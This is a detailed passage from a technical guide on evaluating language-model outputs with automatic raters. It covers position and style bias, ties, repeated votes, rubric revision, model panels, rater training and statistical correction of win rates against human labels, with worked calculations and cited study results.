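The tie rule, which counts a pair as a tie if the verdict reverses when the responses swap places, treats uncertainty as equality. A rater may be unsure because two responses differ a lot, for example if one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the summaries in each pair were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs that the models called ties in both orders averaged 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs that got a winner in both. In the run without a tie option, reversed pairs were barely more alike than consistent ones, averaging 0.876 and 0.868. Similar wording doesn't prove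 equal quality, but these figures give little reason to think that a reversal means the responses are equal.

It is therefore better to record conflicts separately from ties. If the team only wants an overall win rate, it can count each conflict as half a win for both sides. If it needs a verdict on the pair itself, it has several options:

- It can average the probabilities from the two orders, if the rater provides them. This changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.
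- It can show the model its two conflicting answers and ask for a final decision. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, tried this with 25 open models, and average accuracy rose only from 66.2% to 66.8%.
- It can collect more votes or ask a person.

Allowing the rater to declare a tie doesn't reliably reduce conflicts. When Zarei and colleagues added the option, conflicts became more common in six of eight settings, often because a model declared a tie in only one order. The option worked better when the models judged four qualities separately and first wrote an analysis of the summaries. Together, the tie option and the analysis reduced conflicts by 44% to 65%. But the models then declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of those ties were correct.

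### Irrelevant features

Comparing two responses can also draw a rater's attention to differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four models from 2024, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 2.5. They recorded which of two MT-Bench responses each model preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts. The rewritten response won about 35% of the time when the models compared the two responses directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

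Position bias is unlikely to explain the changed verdicts, because the study pooled both orders. But a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, since the study compared each model's verdicts with its own earlier ones, not with people's. Some of the original pairs may have been so close that almost any edit would have changed the result.

A second experiment used pairs of responses that were equal by design. Both responses followed three formatting instructions that a program could check, and the models had to judge only how well each response followed them. One response also had an irrelevant feature, such as an assertive tone. The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, but the scores they gave were tied in 85% to 93% of cases.

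Coarse scores often tie whether or not the responses differ in quality, so these results are weaker evidence for scores than they first appear. A rater that gave every response a 4 would do perfectly in both experiments, because it would tie on every equal pair and no rewriting would change its verdicts. It would still be useless, because it would also tie on every unequal pair. In Landesberg's test, most of the pairs that GPT-5 scored equally had a winner in the reference labels. Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded the scores in the 2025 study, since these were averages weighted by the model's probabilities and would rarely match exactly.

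Coarseness can't explain everything, though. In a third experiment, one response broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions. Both methods usually picked the better response, especially when the other had broken several instructions. When the worse response was also assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while scores were about as accurate as before. A rater that called every pair a tie would have failed this test. Scores seem to be a good choice when the rubric covers something as definite as whether a response follows instructions.

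A team can check its rater by including some pairs of equal quality and some in which one response is clearly better. The rater should declare ties much more often on the equal pairs. The statistics covered earlier that credit correct ties count both errors: picking a winner between equal responses and declaring a tie when one is clearly better.

### Newer evidence on style

The closest newer test, by Lukassen and colleagues, shows that style still affects current models. In one set of pairs, both responses reached the right answer, but one explained it more clearly. Five models from 2026 picked the clearer response 94% to 98% of the time when neither response was altered, and 77% to 84% of the time on average across tests that added padding or an emotional tone to one response. The test covers only comparisons, so it can't show whether current models' scores are more robust.

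The direction of the bias has partly changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded responses, while the 2026 models marked them down. Some of these lower marks may reflect good judgement, because padding or an angry tone can make an explanation harder to follow. A team testing for such effects should add the feature being tested to the better response in some pairs and to the worse one in others. If only the worse responses are padded, a rater that marks down padding will seem more accurate than it is.

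Formatting also affects these judgements. Soumik gave five models pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown with headings and lists. Four of the models strongly preferred Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

The simplest remedy is to strip the formatting or hold all responses to the same length before judging. In the test by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner at first, but only 57% once all the summaries had to be close to a set length. The remedy makes sense only if length and formatting aren't part of what the team wants to measure.

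### Judging each response alone before comparing

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that whether graded scales or comparisons work better depends on the kind of pair. The study used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. In 64 of 100 wrong comparisons on the adversarial pairs, the model correctly explained what was wrong with the worse response but still picked it.

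Their remedy, PREPAIR, has three steps:

1. The model sees the first response alone and writes an assessment of it.
2. It does the same for the second response.
3. It reads both assessments along with the two responses and gives a verdict.

The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels:

| Rater | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: comparison | Adversarial: PREPAIR | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: comparison | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
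|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Tied scores may explain part of the gap on ordinary pairs, because the models gave whole-number scores there. On the adversarial pairs, the scores were weighted by probability and could rarely tie, so the scores' advantage there must have another cause. That advantage was much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trap may matter less for current ones.

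Writing separate assessments helped only if the model hadn't yet seen the other response. When GPT-3.5 Turbo saw both responses before assessing each in turn, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 37.6%, hardly better than with a plain comparison.

Liu and colleagues tested PREPAIR independently on their 25 open models. It had the best average accuracy of 15 methods, at 67.9% compared with 66.2% for a plain comparison. It raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 53.5% to 61.8%, but lowered it from 66.0% to 63.8% on the other difficult dataset, which involved long and specific requests for summaries. PREPAIR was especially useful for weaker models, and it ranked only seventh when each method was paired with the model that suited it best.

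PREPAIR uses three calls to judge a single pair instead of one. It adds fewer calls per comparison when each response appears in many comparisons, because the team can reuse the assessments.

### Repeated votes

A rater may also give different verdicts when it judges the same pair again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs 50 times each. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, so a 40–10 split gives a flip rate of 20%. The average was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because a few very unstable pairs raised the average.

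Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of responses that were close in quality, both scoring above 9 out of 10 on average, which exaggerates the problem. The steadier half had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other half 23.6%. If only one pair in ten were as unstable as the second group, the overall rate would be about 5%. The study also shuffled the order of the responses between votes, so some flips may come from position bias.

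Close pairs also matter less when the goal is to rank systems. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the comparisons that cause most of the measured inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for recovering a human ranking. A wrong verdict between two nearly equal responses does little harm unless such verdicts regularly favour the same system.

Taking a majority vote reduces random flips, but how quickly depends on how evenly the votes are split. If the votes are independent and there are no ties, the chance that the majority picks the rater's usual favourite is as follows:

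| Share of single votes for the favourite | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% |

In Yagubyan's data, a single vote matched the 50-vote verdict 86.6% of the time. On average, it took 11 votes to match it 95% of the time. Three were enough for the steadier pairs, but 50 were too few for the most unstable ones. Collecting 11 votes on every pair would be wasteful, so a team can start with one vote in each presentation order and add more only where the two conflict.

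The 50-vote verdict is also only the model's usual answer, which may be wrong. When Liu and colleagues had models write out their reasoning nine times and took the majority verdict, average accuracy was 66.2%, the same as for one plain verdict. Rewording Yagubyan's prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and extra votes with the same prompt would not have revealed this.

### Circular preferences

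A rater can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which makes it impossible to rank the three. Without ties, there are eight possible sets of verdicts on the three pairs, two of them circular, so random verdicts would be circular a quarter of the time. Tripathi and colleagues found circular preferences in 10.8% of samples with the smaller of two Llama 3 models and 7.6% with the larger.

Most circular judgements probably come from position bias and noise. Zarei and colleagues looked only at sets of three summaries in which every pair had the same winner whichever summary came first, and at most 1.7% of those sets were circular. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets met that condition, depending on the model and layout, so more than half had at least one pair without a consistent winner.

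Judging both orders therefore removes many of the cycles. If some remain, the Bradley-Terry model can still produce a ranking. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues extend this model to several raters and estimate each rater's reliability from the comparisons alone. Their method agreed with people better than simple averaging did, and raters with higher estimated reliability also tended to produce fewer cycles. But a lack of cycles doesn't prove that a rater is good, since one that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle.

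### What a verdict leaves out

A win rate depends on the opponent. Suppose system X has a Bradley-Terry strength of 16 and system Y has 8. Against an opponent with a strength of 1, X wins 94% of the time and Y 89%. Against an opponent with a strength of 8, X wins 67% and Y 50%. The gap grows from 5 points to 17, although neither system has changed. Opponents of similar strength make good systems easier to tell apart, and a report should name the opponent.

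A model's preference between two responses can depend on a third. Tripathi and colleagues found that when the Llama 3 models ranked three responses at a time, replacing one response changed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

A verdict also gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one. Suppose a new model scores 0.2 points higher than the old one on each of six prompts and 3 points lower on each of four others. It wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average score is 1.08 points lower. The team can also ask how large each win was, for example slight, clear or decisive, or it can keep the scores.

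A win also doesn't mean the response is good, as the two wrong answers to the arithmetic question in the first section showed. A "both bad" option helps with individual pairs, but a team that needs to know whether a model meets a standard should score each response against that standard.

### The number of comparisons

Comparing every pair among *n* responses takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements, or twice as many if each pair is judged in both orders. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 9,750 pairs. It estimates that repeating its checks with human experts would take 100 days and cost about $82,000.

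A team can usually manage with far fewer:

- **Random pairs.** If each of 100 responses takes part in 20 comparisons, the total is 1,000. A chain of comparisons has to connect every response to every other, because otherwise a Bradley-Terry fit can't place separate groups on one scale.
- **Scores first.** The team scores every response once and compares only those with similar scores. This works well if it mainly cares about the top few, but a good response with a badly wrong score may never get a second look.
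- **Sorting.** A standard sorting method can rank 100 responses with fewer than 600 comparisons. It assumes that preferences aren't circular, and one wrong verdict can put a response far from its proper place.
- **A knockout.** Finding a single winner takes only 99 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response.

To rank systems, the team can also compare different pairs on different prompts, instead of comparing every pair on every prompt.

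### Choosing verdicts, scores or both

| Situation | Use | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two systems whose responses often get the same score | Verdicts, in both orders | How often the two orders conflict |
| Applying a pass mark or following quality over time | Scores | Whether scores are too high or too low near the pass mark |
| Checking definite requirements, such as following instructions | Scores | Whether scores drop when a response breaks a requirement |
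| Judging responses that may look good but be wrong | Scores, or a comparison after assessing each response alone | Whether a change of tone or length changes the result |
| Ranking many responses | Scores for all, then verdicts on close ones | How often scores tie |
| Deciding whether a new model is both better than the old one and good enough to release | Both | Whether the scores and verdicts favour the same model |

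## Raising agreement with human raters and what it costs

When an automatic rater disagrees with a person, the person may have made a mistake, the rubric may be unclear, or the automatic rater may have rated the response incorrectly. Each problem needs a different fix, so a team that rewrites its prompt before reading the disagreements is mostly guessing at the cause.

### The revision loop

The team starts by dividing its human-rated items into a development set, which it studies while making changes, and a test set, which it leaves alone until the end. All responses to the same prompt belong in the same set, because otherwise the test items are partly familiar. With 200 items, an even split is reasonable. The work then goes in a loop:

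1. Run the automatic rater on the development set and measure its agreement with people, alongside the human baseline.
2. Read the disagreements, largest first, together with the rater's explanations.
3. Decide whether the person, the rubric or the model is at fault.
4. Change one thing.
5. Run the rater on the whole development set again, since a change that fixes five items can break six others.

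When a human rater and the model disagree, the human is probably wrong if a second person, who hasn't seen either score, agrees with the model. The second person should also re-rate some items on which the first person and the model agreed. Otherwise, every correction moves the labels towards the model's scores, and agreement rises even though the model is no better at rating.

The rubric is probably at fault if people also disagree about the item, or if most of the disagreements are in the same direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three models judged whether responses met the items in a rubric. When experts said that a response failed an item, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time. Overall, the models were stricter than the experts, probably because people and models treated partly met items differently. Adding a sentence to the rubric about how to judge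 these items could resolve the difference.

The model is at fault if the rubric is clear but the rater's explanation misreports the response or ignores a rule. In the workshop talk *Building Metrics That Actually Work*, Karam (2025) suggests a quick way to find such faults. The developer deliberately damages a good output, for example by removing information, and checks whether the relevant score falls.

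### One disagreement and the rubric it changed

*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of short stories that people scored for complexity from 1 to 5. One story, which people scored 2, describes an ordinary routine at home, then jumps to snow and vague talk of a "gift" and "danger". Claude gave it a 1 because it read like disconnected fragments, while DeepSeek gave it a 3 because the surreal, disjointed parts added some complexity.

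The human score looks reasonable, and both models described the story accurately. They disagreed about whether loose, undeveloped ideas count as complexity, which the rubric left unclear. Under the rubric, stories with "few elaborate elements" get a 2, and stories with some complexity that lack depth in places get a 3. Both models also noted that the story strayed from its prompt, although under the instructions this should affect only a separate relevance score. If it influenced the scores, that was the models' mistake.

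With the revised rubric, the rater lists the story's elements and then judges whether they are developed and connected. A 2 now means that the story has few elements and that they are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected. A 3 requires several elements, even if they lack depth or don't fit together well. Both models gave the story a 2 with this rubric.

Fixing one item is weak evidence that agreement has improved overall, so the whole set has to be scored again. One rubric raised the average Kendall's tau with human complexity scores across four models from 0.428 to 0.512. A second rubric, produced by the same procedure from another model's reasoning, lowered it to 0.401, although both rubrics probably looked sensible.

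### Thirty prompts and fifty items

A team that tries many prompts on a small set of items will overfit, which means choosing a prompt that suits those items by luck. For example, a team might write 30 prompts that would each agree with people on 70% of items in the long run, test them all on the same 50 items and keep the best.

The number of matches for one prompt has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 3.2 items, or 6.5 percentage points. A single prompt has an 8% chance of matching people on 40 or more of the 50 items. If the 30 results are independent, the chance that at least one prompt does so is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or 92%. On average, the best-scoring prompt appears to agree with people 83% of the time, although its true rate is 70%.

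Real prompts for the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which reduces the problem. If their results correlate at 0.5, the winning prompt scores about 79% on average, which is still nine points too high. Using more items also helps. With 200 items and independent results, the winning prompt scores about 76.5% on average.

The test set shows the true rate because the team did not use it to make the choice. This works only once: if the team changes the prompt after seeing the test result, those items become development items and the team needs new ones for testing.

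A rater's agreement with people on a test set also may not carry over to new material. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reused a rater that had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories. On pairs of stories from newer models, the rater preferred the reasoning model's story 98.3% of the time, compared with 55.2% for people. The paper therefore recommends checking a chosen rater against human judgements again before applying it to a new kind of text.

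### Clearer criteria and worked examples

Rewriting the criteria takes the least effort of any change, since it needs no labels beyond those used to measure the result. The gain depends on what the original criteria lacked. For one chatbot task, Zhang and colleagues started from a rubric with a detailed scale but no procedure. Adding a procedure raised Kendall's tau from 0.354 to 0.374, while improving the scale raised it only to 0.359. For a summary rubric that lacked a detailed scale, improving the scale helped more than adding a procedure.

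Rewriting rubrics without first diagnosing the problem seems to do little for current models. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the rubrics for three datasets. On all three, the new rubrics made no detectable difference to how well a panel of five models agreed with people.

Worked examples show the rater how people distinguish one score from the next. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra context and three scored essays, one good, one average and one poor. Agreement improved significantly on all 13 essay criteria compared with separate calls without examples. On word choice in one set of essays, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. With Llama 3.1 70B, the same change raised agreement significantly on two criteria and lowered it significantly on three.

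The examples should match the task closely. When GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions, examples raised agreement only from 0.464 to 0.471, probably because they answered different questions. Explanations in the examples may matter too. When Huynh and colleagues used three examples instead of the original 10 to 18, GPT-4o's agreement fell on the two essay tasks whose examples included explanations and rose on the one whose examples didn't.

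Three examples per rubric cost few labels, but the team must leave those items out when it measures agreement.

### Stronger models and score probabilities

Switching to a stronger model raises the price per call but requires no new training labels. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of 100 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close behind at 73.9%, but its kappa was much lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking.

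A strong model can still agree poorly with expert judgement. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three recent models score legal reasoning about human rights cases. GPT-5.5 followed the human ranking best, but its rank correlation was only 0.33. All three models still ranked the three setups under test in the same order as the human annotators, so they would have been good enough for choosing a setup.

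The probability-weighted average described earlier costs nothing extra if the provider reveals the probabilities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average consistently beat the most likely score, whether the model judged one response, two or a longer list.

However, written reasoning often cancels the benefit of averaging, because a model that writes out its reasoning before scoring usually puts nearly all its probability on one score. Leaving out the reasoning often improved the results, in one case by 6.5 percentage points. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so a team should compare reasoning without averaging and averaging without reasoning on its own development set.

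### Panels of different models

If several models make different mistakes, a majority vote should cancel many of them, whereas asking one model repeatedly can remove only that model's random errors. However, different models often make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much they overlap. Nine models from seven companies' model families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets about what follows from a sentence or best explains a situation. The majority of 100 people supplied each reference label. On the first dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

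*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Adding models with the same correlation could not raise *n* above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

| Dataset | Independent votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best model |
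|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Giving better models more weight barely helped. Even with access to the correct answers, the weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors.

Verga and colleagues had found in 2024 that panels of smaller models beat a single large one. Kohli reconciles the two results by pointing out that Verga's panels were compared with an average rater, not the best one. But a team needs enough human labels to identify the best model for its task. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI, so the best model on one task may not be the best on another. A panel of three to five models is a reasonable hedge when a team has very few labels, but with a few hundred it can usually pick one good model and avoid the extra calls.

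Kohli's main tests all had fairly definite answers. The errors that models share may be worse on subjective qualities, because a vote among models with the same taste will mostly confirm that taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that the best single model matched people about as well as a held-out person did on task quality, but fell well short on both of the paper's subjective rubrics.

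### Rubrics that a program revises

A program can also run the revision loop, with a model writing the new criteria. An early version was AutoCalibrate, from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*. It works in three stages:

1. GPT-4 reads a handful of texts with expert scores and guesses the criteria behind them. It does this many times with different examples, which for summaries produced 60 drafts.
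2. The program scores the expert-rated texts with each draft and keeps the drafts that correlate best with the experts.
3. GPT-4 sees texts on which a draft disagreed strongly with the experts and revises it. The program then keeps the best version overall.

Adding the criteria to the GPT-4 prompt raised the average Spearman correlation by 0.04 to 0.06 on each of four groups of tests. The gain came mostly from having criteria at all, since leaving out the revision stage lowered the correlation by only 0.01 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues published the method at a conference in 2024, and it is now mainly of historical interest. It also risks overfitting, because the algorithm uses the same expert labels to write the drafts, filter them and choose the best one. A correlation measured on those labels would be too high, for the reason shown in the 30-prompt example.

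*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines many criteria instead of looking for one perfect rubric. A model reads a task description and some human feedback, which can be as simple as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and writes 17 candidate measures, including single criteria and full rubrics. The program adds suitable measures from a bank of 48 existing ones and runs the 30 most promising on the rated items. A regression then sets the weight of each measure.

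AutoMetrics uses partial least squares because an ordinary regression would be erratic with nearly as many measures as rated items. Partial least squares weights each measure in proportion to its correlation with the human ratings, so measures with correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 get weights in the ratio 4 to 3 to 0. AutoMetrics then keeps the five measures with the largest weights, fits the regression again, and drops any model-written measure that gets a negative weight.

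The table shows Kendall's tau with human feedback on test items:

| Task | Qwen3-32B, plain prompt | Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics | GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code edits | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
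| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

AutoMetrics improved nine of the ten results, though some gains are within the margin of error and a tau of 0.15 for code edits is still poor. The exception was travel plans, which had only 37 training items. With so few, some measures will match the human ratings by chance. On the three datasets large enough to test this, performance levelled off at about 80 labels. Below that number, Ryan and colleagues leave out the bank of existing measures, which are the most likely to match by chance. They also found that agreement falls if a team builds the measures with one model and runs them with another, so a team that upgrades its model has to repeat the process.

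Zhang and colleagues produced the story rubric described above by reconstructing the reasons behind human scores. A reasoning model scores each item 16 times, and the program keeps the first explanation that reaches the human score. A model then turns the explanations into step-by-step instructions and descriptions of each score. The descriptions draw on 50 explanations per score, which requires about 250 rated items on a 5-point scale.

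Across eight tasks, these rubrics raised the average tau of four large models from 0.316 to 0.361, or to 0.341 when a different reasoning model supplied the explanations. An explanation that leads to the right score may not match the human rater's own reasoning, but it only has to be useful. For the datasets with several raters, Zhang and colleagues removed the items on which people disagreed most, so gains may differ on messier data.

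All three methods learn from human labels. Han and Kim tested whether models could find the unclear parts of a rubric by themselves, which would be much cheaper. Five current models from three companies scored items clause by clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the models disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses.

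On SummEval, the models' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, and the control edits produced almost none of that gain. The models' agreement with the human experts didn't detectably change (difference in tau −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, in medicine and dialogue, the method had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues revised a rubric for how engaging a story was, the models agreed less with one another (the ICC fell from 0.883 to 0.810) but more with people (tau rose from 0.303 to 0.380). A team therefore can't use agreement among models to tell whether a rubric has improved. Automatic revision needs human labels, and even then it may not help. RAND tried automatic prompt tuning and got disappointing results.

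### Training a rater

Training changes the model itself, so it is possible only with open models or through a provider's training service. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model with 8 billion parameters on their reconstructed explanations, separately for each task. Its average tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281. When they trained it on the scores alone, the average was 0.191, so the gain came from the explanations. But on story engagement, tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048, possibly because there were too few good examples. Even after training, the small model did worse on average than the large models did with the original rubrics.

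*Judging with Confidence*, the 2025 paper led by Google researchers, trains raters to predict how people's preferences divide. Li and colleagues have the model state a probability *p* that response B is better. If each pair has only one human verdict, the model receives a reward of

1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the person preferred B and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80% of people prefer B. A model that answers 1 earns a full reward 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.80. A model that answers 0.8 earns 0.96 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, an average of 0.84. The best answer is always the true share, so the model can learn how divided people are without ever seeing two verdicts on the same pair.

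Li and colleagues compared this with supervised training on the average of ten verdicts per pair. Both methods used 50,000 verdicts:

| | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before training | 80.7% | 73.8% |
| Agreement after training on 5,000 pairs, ten verdicts each | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| Agreement after training on 50,000 pairs, one verdict each | 87.1% | 85.8% |
| Same winner in both orders, before training | 79.6% | 65.3% |
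| Same winner in both orders, 50,000 pairs | 89.3% | 90.1% |

The result suggests that adding pairs helps more than collecting more verdicts per pair, but the two training methods also differed, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole gap.

More importantly, no people took part in this experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the verdicts while playing a range of personas, so the table measures agreement with Gemini. The team also tested the trained models on 1,000 pairs that three people had judged. The trained Gemma model agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with a published 66.5% for GPT-4. That is encouraging, but without a figure for the untrained Gemma on those pairs, it's unclear how much the training helped.

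A team that wants only better probabilities should try temperature scaling first, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number chosen using labelled items. For Gemma, it reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.116 to 0.084, which was better than supervised training (0.097) and close to the reward method (0.076). But it can't improve the verdicts, because it never changes which response is ahead.

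### When to stop

The human baseline gives the team a target. Before starting, it should decide how far below the baseline the rater may fall, for example by 5 percentage points. After each round, it calculates the rater's agreement minus the baseline on the same items, with a 95% interval:

- If the whole interval is above −5, the team stops and runs the test set.
- If the whole interval is below −5, it tries the next change. After three changes in a row without a clear gain, it should move to a more expensive method or leave the task to people.
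- If the interval includes −5, it needs more labels. Trying more prompts on the same items would mostly produce lucky winners.

Suppose a held-out person matches the other raters on 80 of 100 items and the automatic rater matches them on 78. Only the person matched them on nine items, and only the automatic rater did on seven. The difference is −2 points, with a standard error of about √(9 + 7) / 100, or 4 points, so the interval runs from about −10 to +6. The automatic rater may be as good as a person or much worse. If the difference stayed at −2, the team would need about 700 items to show that the shortfall is under 5 points, while 100 items would be just about enough to show that it is under 10.

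The final decision should rest on the same calculation run on the test set, because the choices the team made using the development set bias that set's result upwards.

Few teams publish how long this work took. Papers usually report the number of labels or model calls, but not the hours people spent reading disagreements. Karam's workshop, run by a company that sells scoring models, used about 120 meeting summaries with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. One attendee estimated that evaluation took 80% of development time in their AI work, compared with 30% for testing in an earlier software job. This is one person's impression, but few other first-hand figures are available.

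The computing costs are small and much easier to find. Han and Kim's whole experiment took 129,770 model calls and 24 hours, and cost $237. At the $35 an hour that Zheng and colleagues paid their raters in 2023, $237 would pay for less than seven hours of human rating.

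## Correcting the rater's results with human labels

An automatic rater that makes many mistakes can still yield a sound win rate or average score if a team measures those mistakes on a sample that people have also judged, then corrects the overall result for them. This doesn't show which individual judgements were wrong, but a team doesn't need to know that if it only wants to find out whether a new model beats an old one.

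### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a rater compares a new model with an old one on 2,000 pairs, with no ties allowed, and reports that the new model won 60% of them. People have judged another 200 pairs and called 100 of them wins and 100 losses. The rater recognised 85 of those wins, but it also called 25 of the losses wins. If *w* is the share of the 2,000 pairs that people would call wins, then

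0.60 = 0.85*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*)

*w* = (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 58.3%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automatic raters.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. At other win rates they don't:

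| True win rate | Rate this rater reports |
|---|---|
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 90% | 79% |

The rater shrinks every gap between two systems to 60% of its true size, because 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. Dividing by 0.60 restores the gap but also magnifies any error in the other numbers. If the rater reported only 20% wins, the formula would give a win rate of −8%, which would be a sign that the error rates don't fit the new data or that the sample was too small.

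### A wider interval

The two error rates are themselves estimates from 100 pairs each, and the interval has to allow for that. Let *p* be the reported rate from *n* pairs, *a* the share of wins that the rater recognises (from *m*₁ pairs) and *b* the share of losses that it calls wins (from *m*₂ pairs). The standard error is approximately

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *w*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *w*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₂ ) / (*a* − *b*)

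In the example, the three terms under the root are 0.00012, 0.00043 and 0.00033, so most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled pairs:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's verdicts, ignoring its mistakes | 60.0% | ±2.1 points |
| Corrected, if the team knew the error rates exactly | 58.3% | ±3.6 points |
| Corrected, with error rates from 200 pairs | 58.3% | ±9.7 points |

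The last interval includes 50%, so the new model may be no better than the old one. Running the rater on more pairs would hardly narrow the interval, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin to 9.0 points. Four times as many human labels would reduce it to 5.8 points.

The team would have done better to ignore the rater and count the wins in 200 random pairs judged by people, which gives a margin of error of 6.8 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a rater that is equally good at recognising wins and losses must be right more than 85% of the time before the corrected rate has a smaller margin of error than the same number of human labels alone, even when the systems are evenly matched. None of the seven raters they tested on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of human votes, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate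 enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Corrected intervals do contain the true value about as often as they should, but they can be wide. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, with average margins between 9 and 13 points.

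### How the labelled sample was chosen

Unlike counting human wins, the error-rate correction doesn't require the labelled pairs to have the same mix of wins and losses as the new ones. A team can label equal numbers of wins and losses, as in the example, provided that the rater makes mistakes at the same rates on the new pairs as on the labelled ones.

This doesn't work if the team picks the items by the rater's own verdict. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) used Gemini to detect when a voice model had started talking gibberish. Eight listeners checked 40 clips, half of which Gemini had labelled gibberish and half normal. Gemini agreed with the majority of listeners on 36 and missed gibberish in the other four. The paper warns that the 90% agreement may not hold on real data, where the split isn't even.

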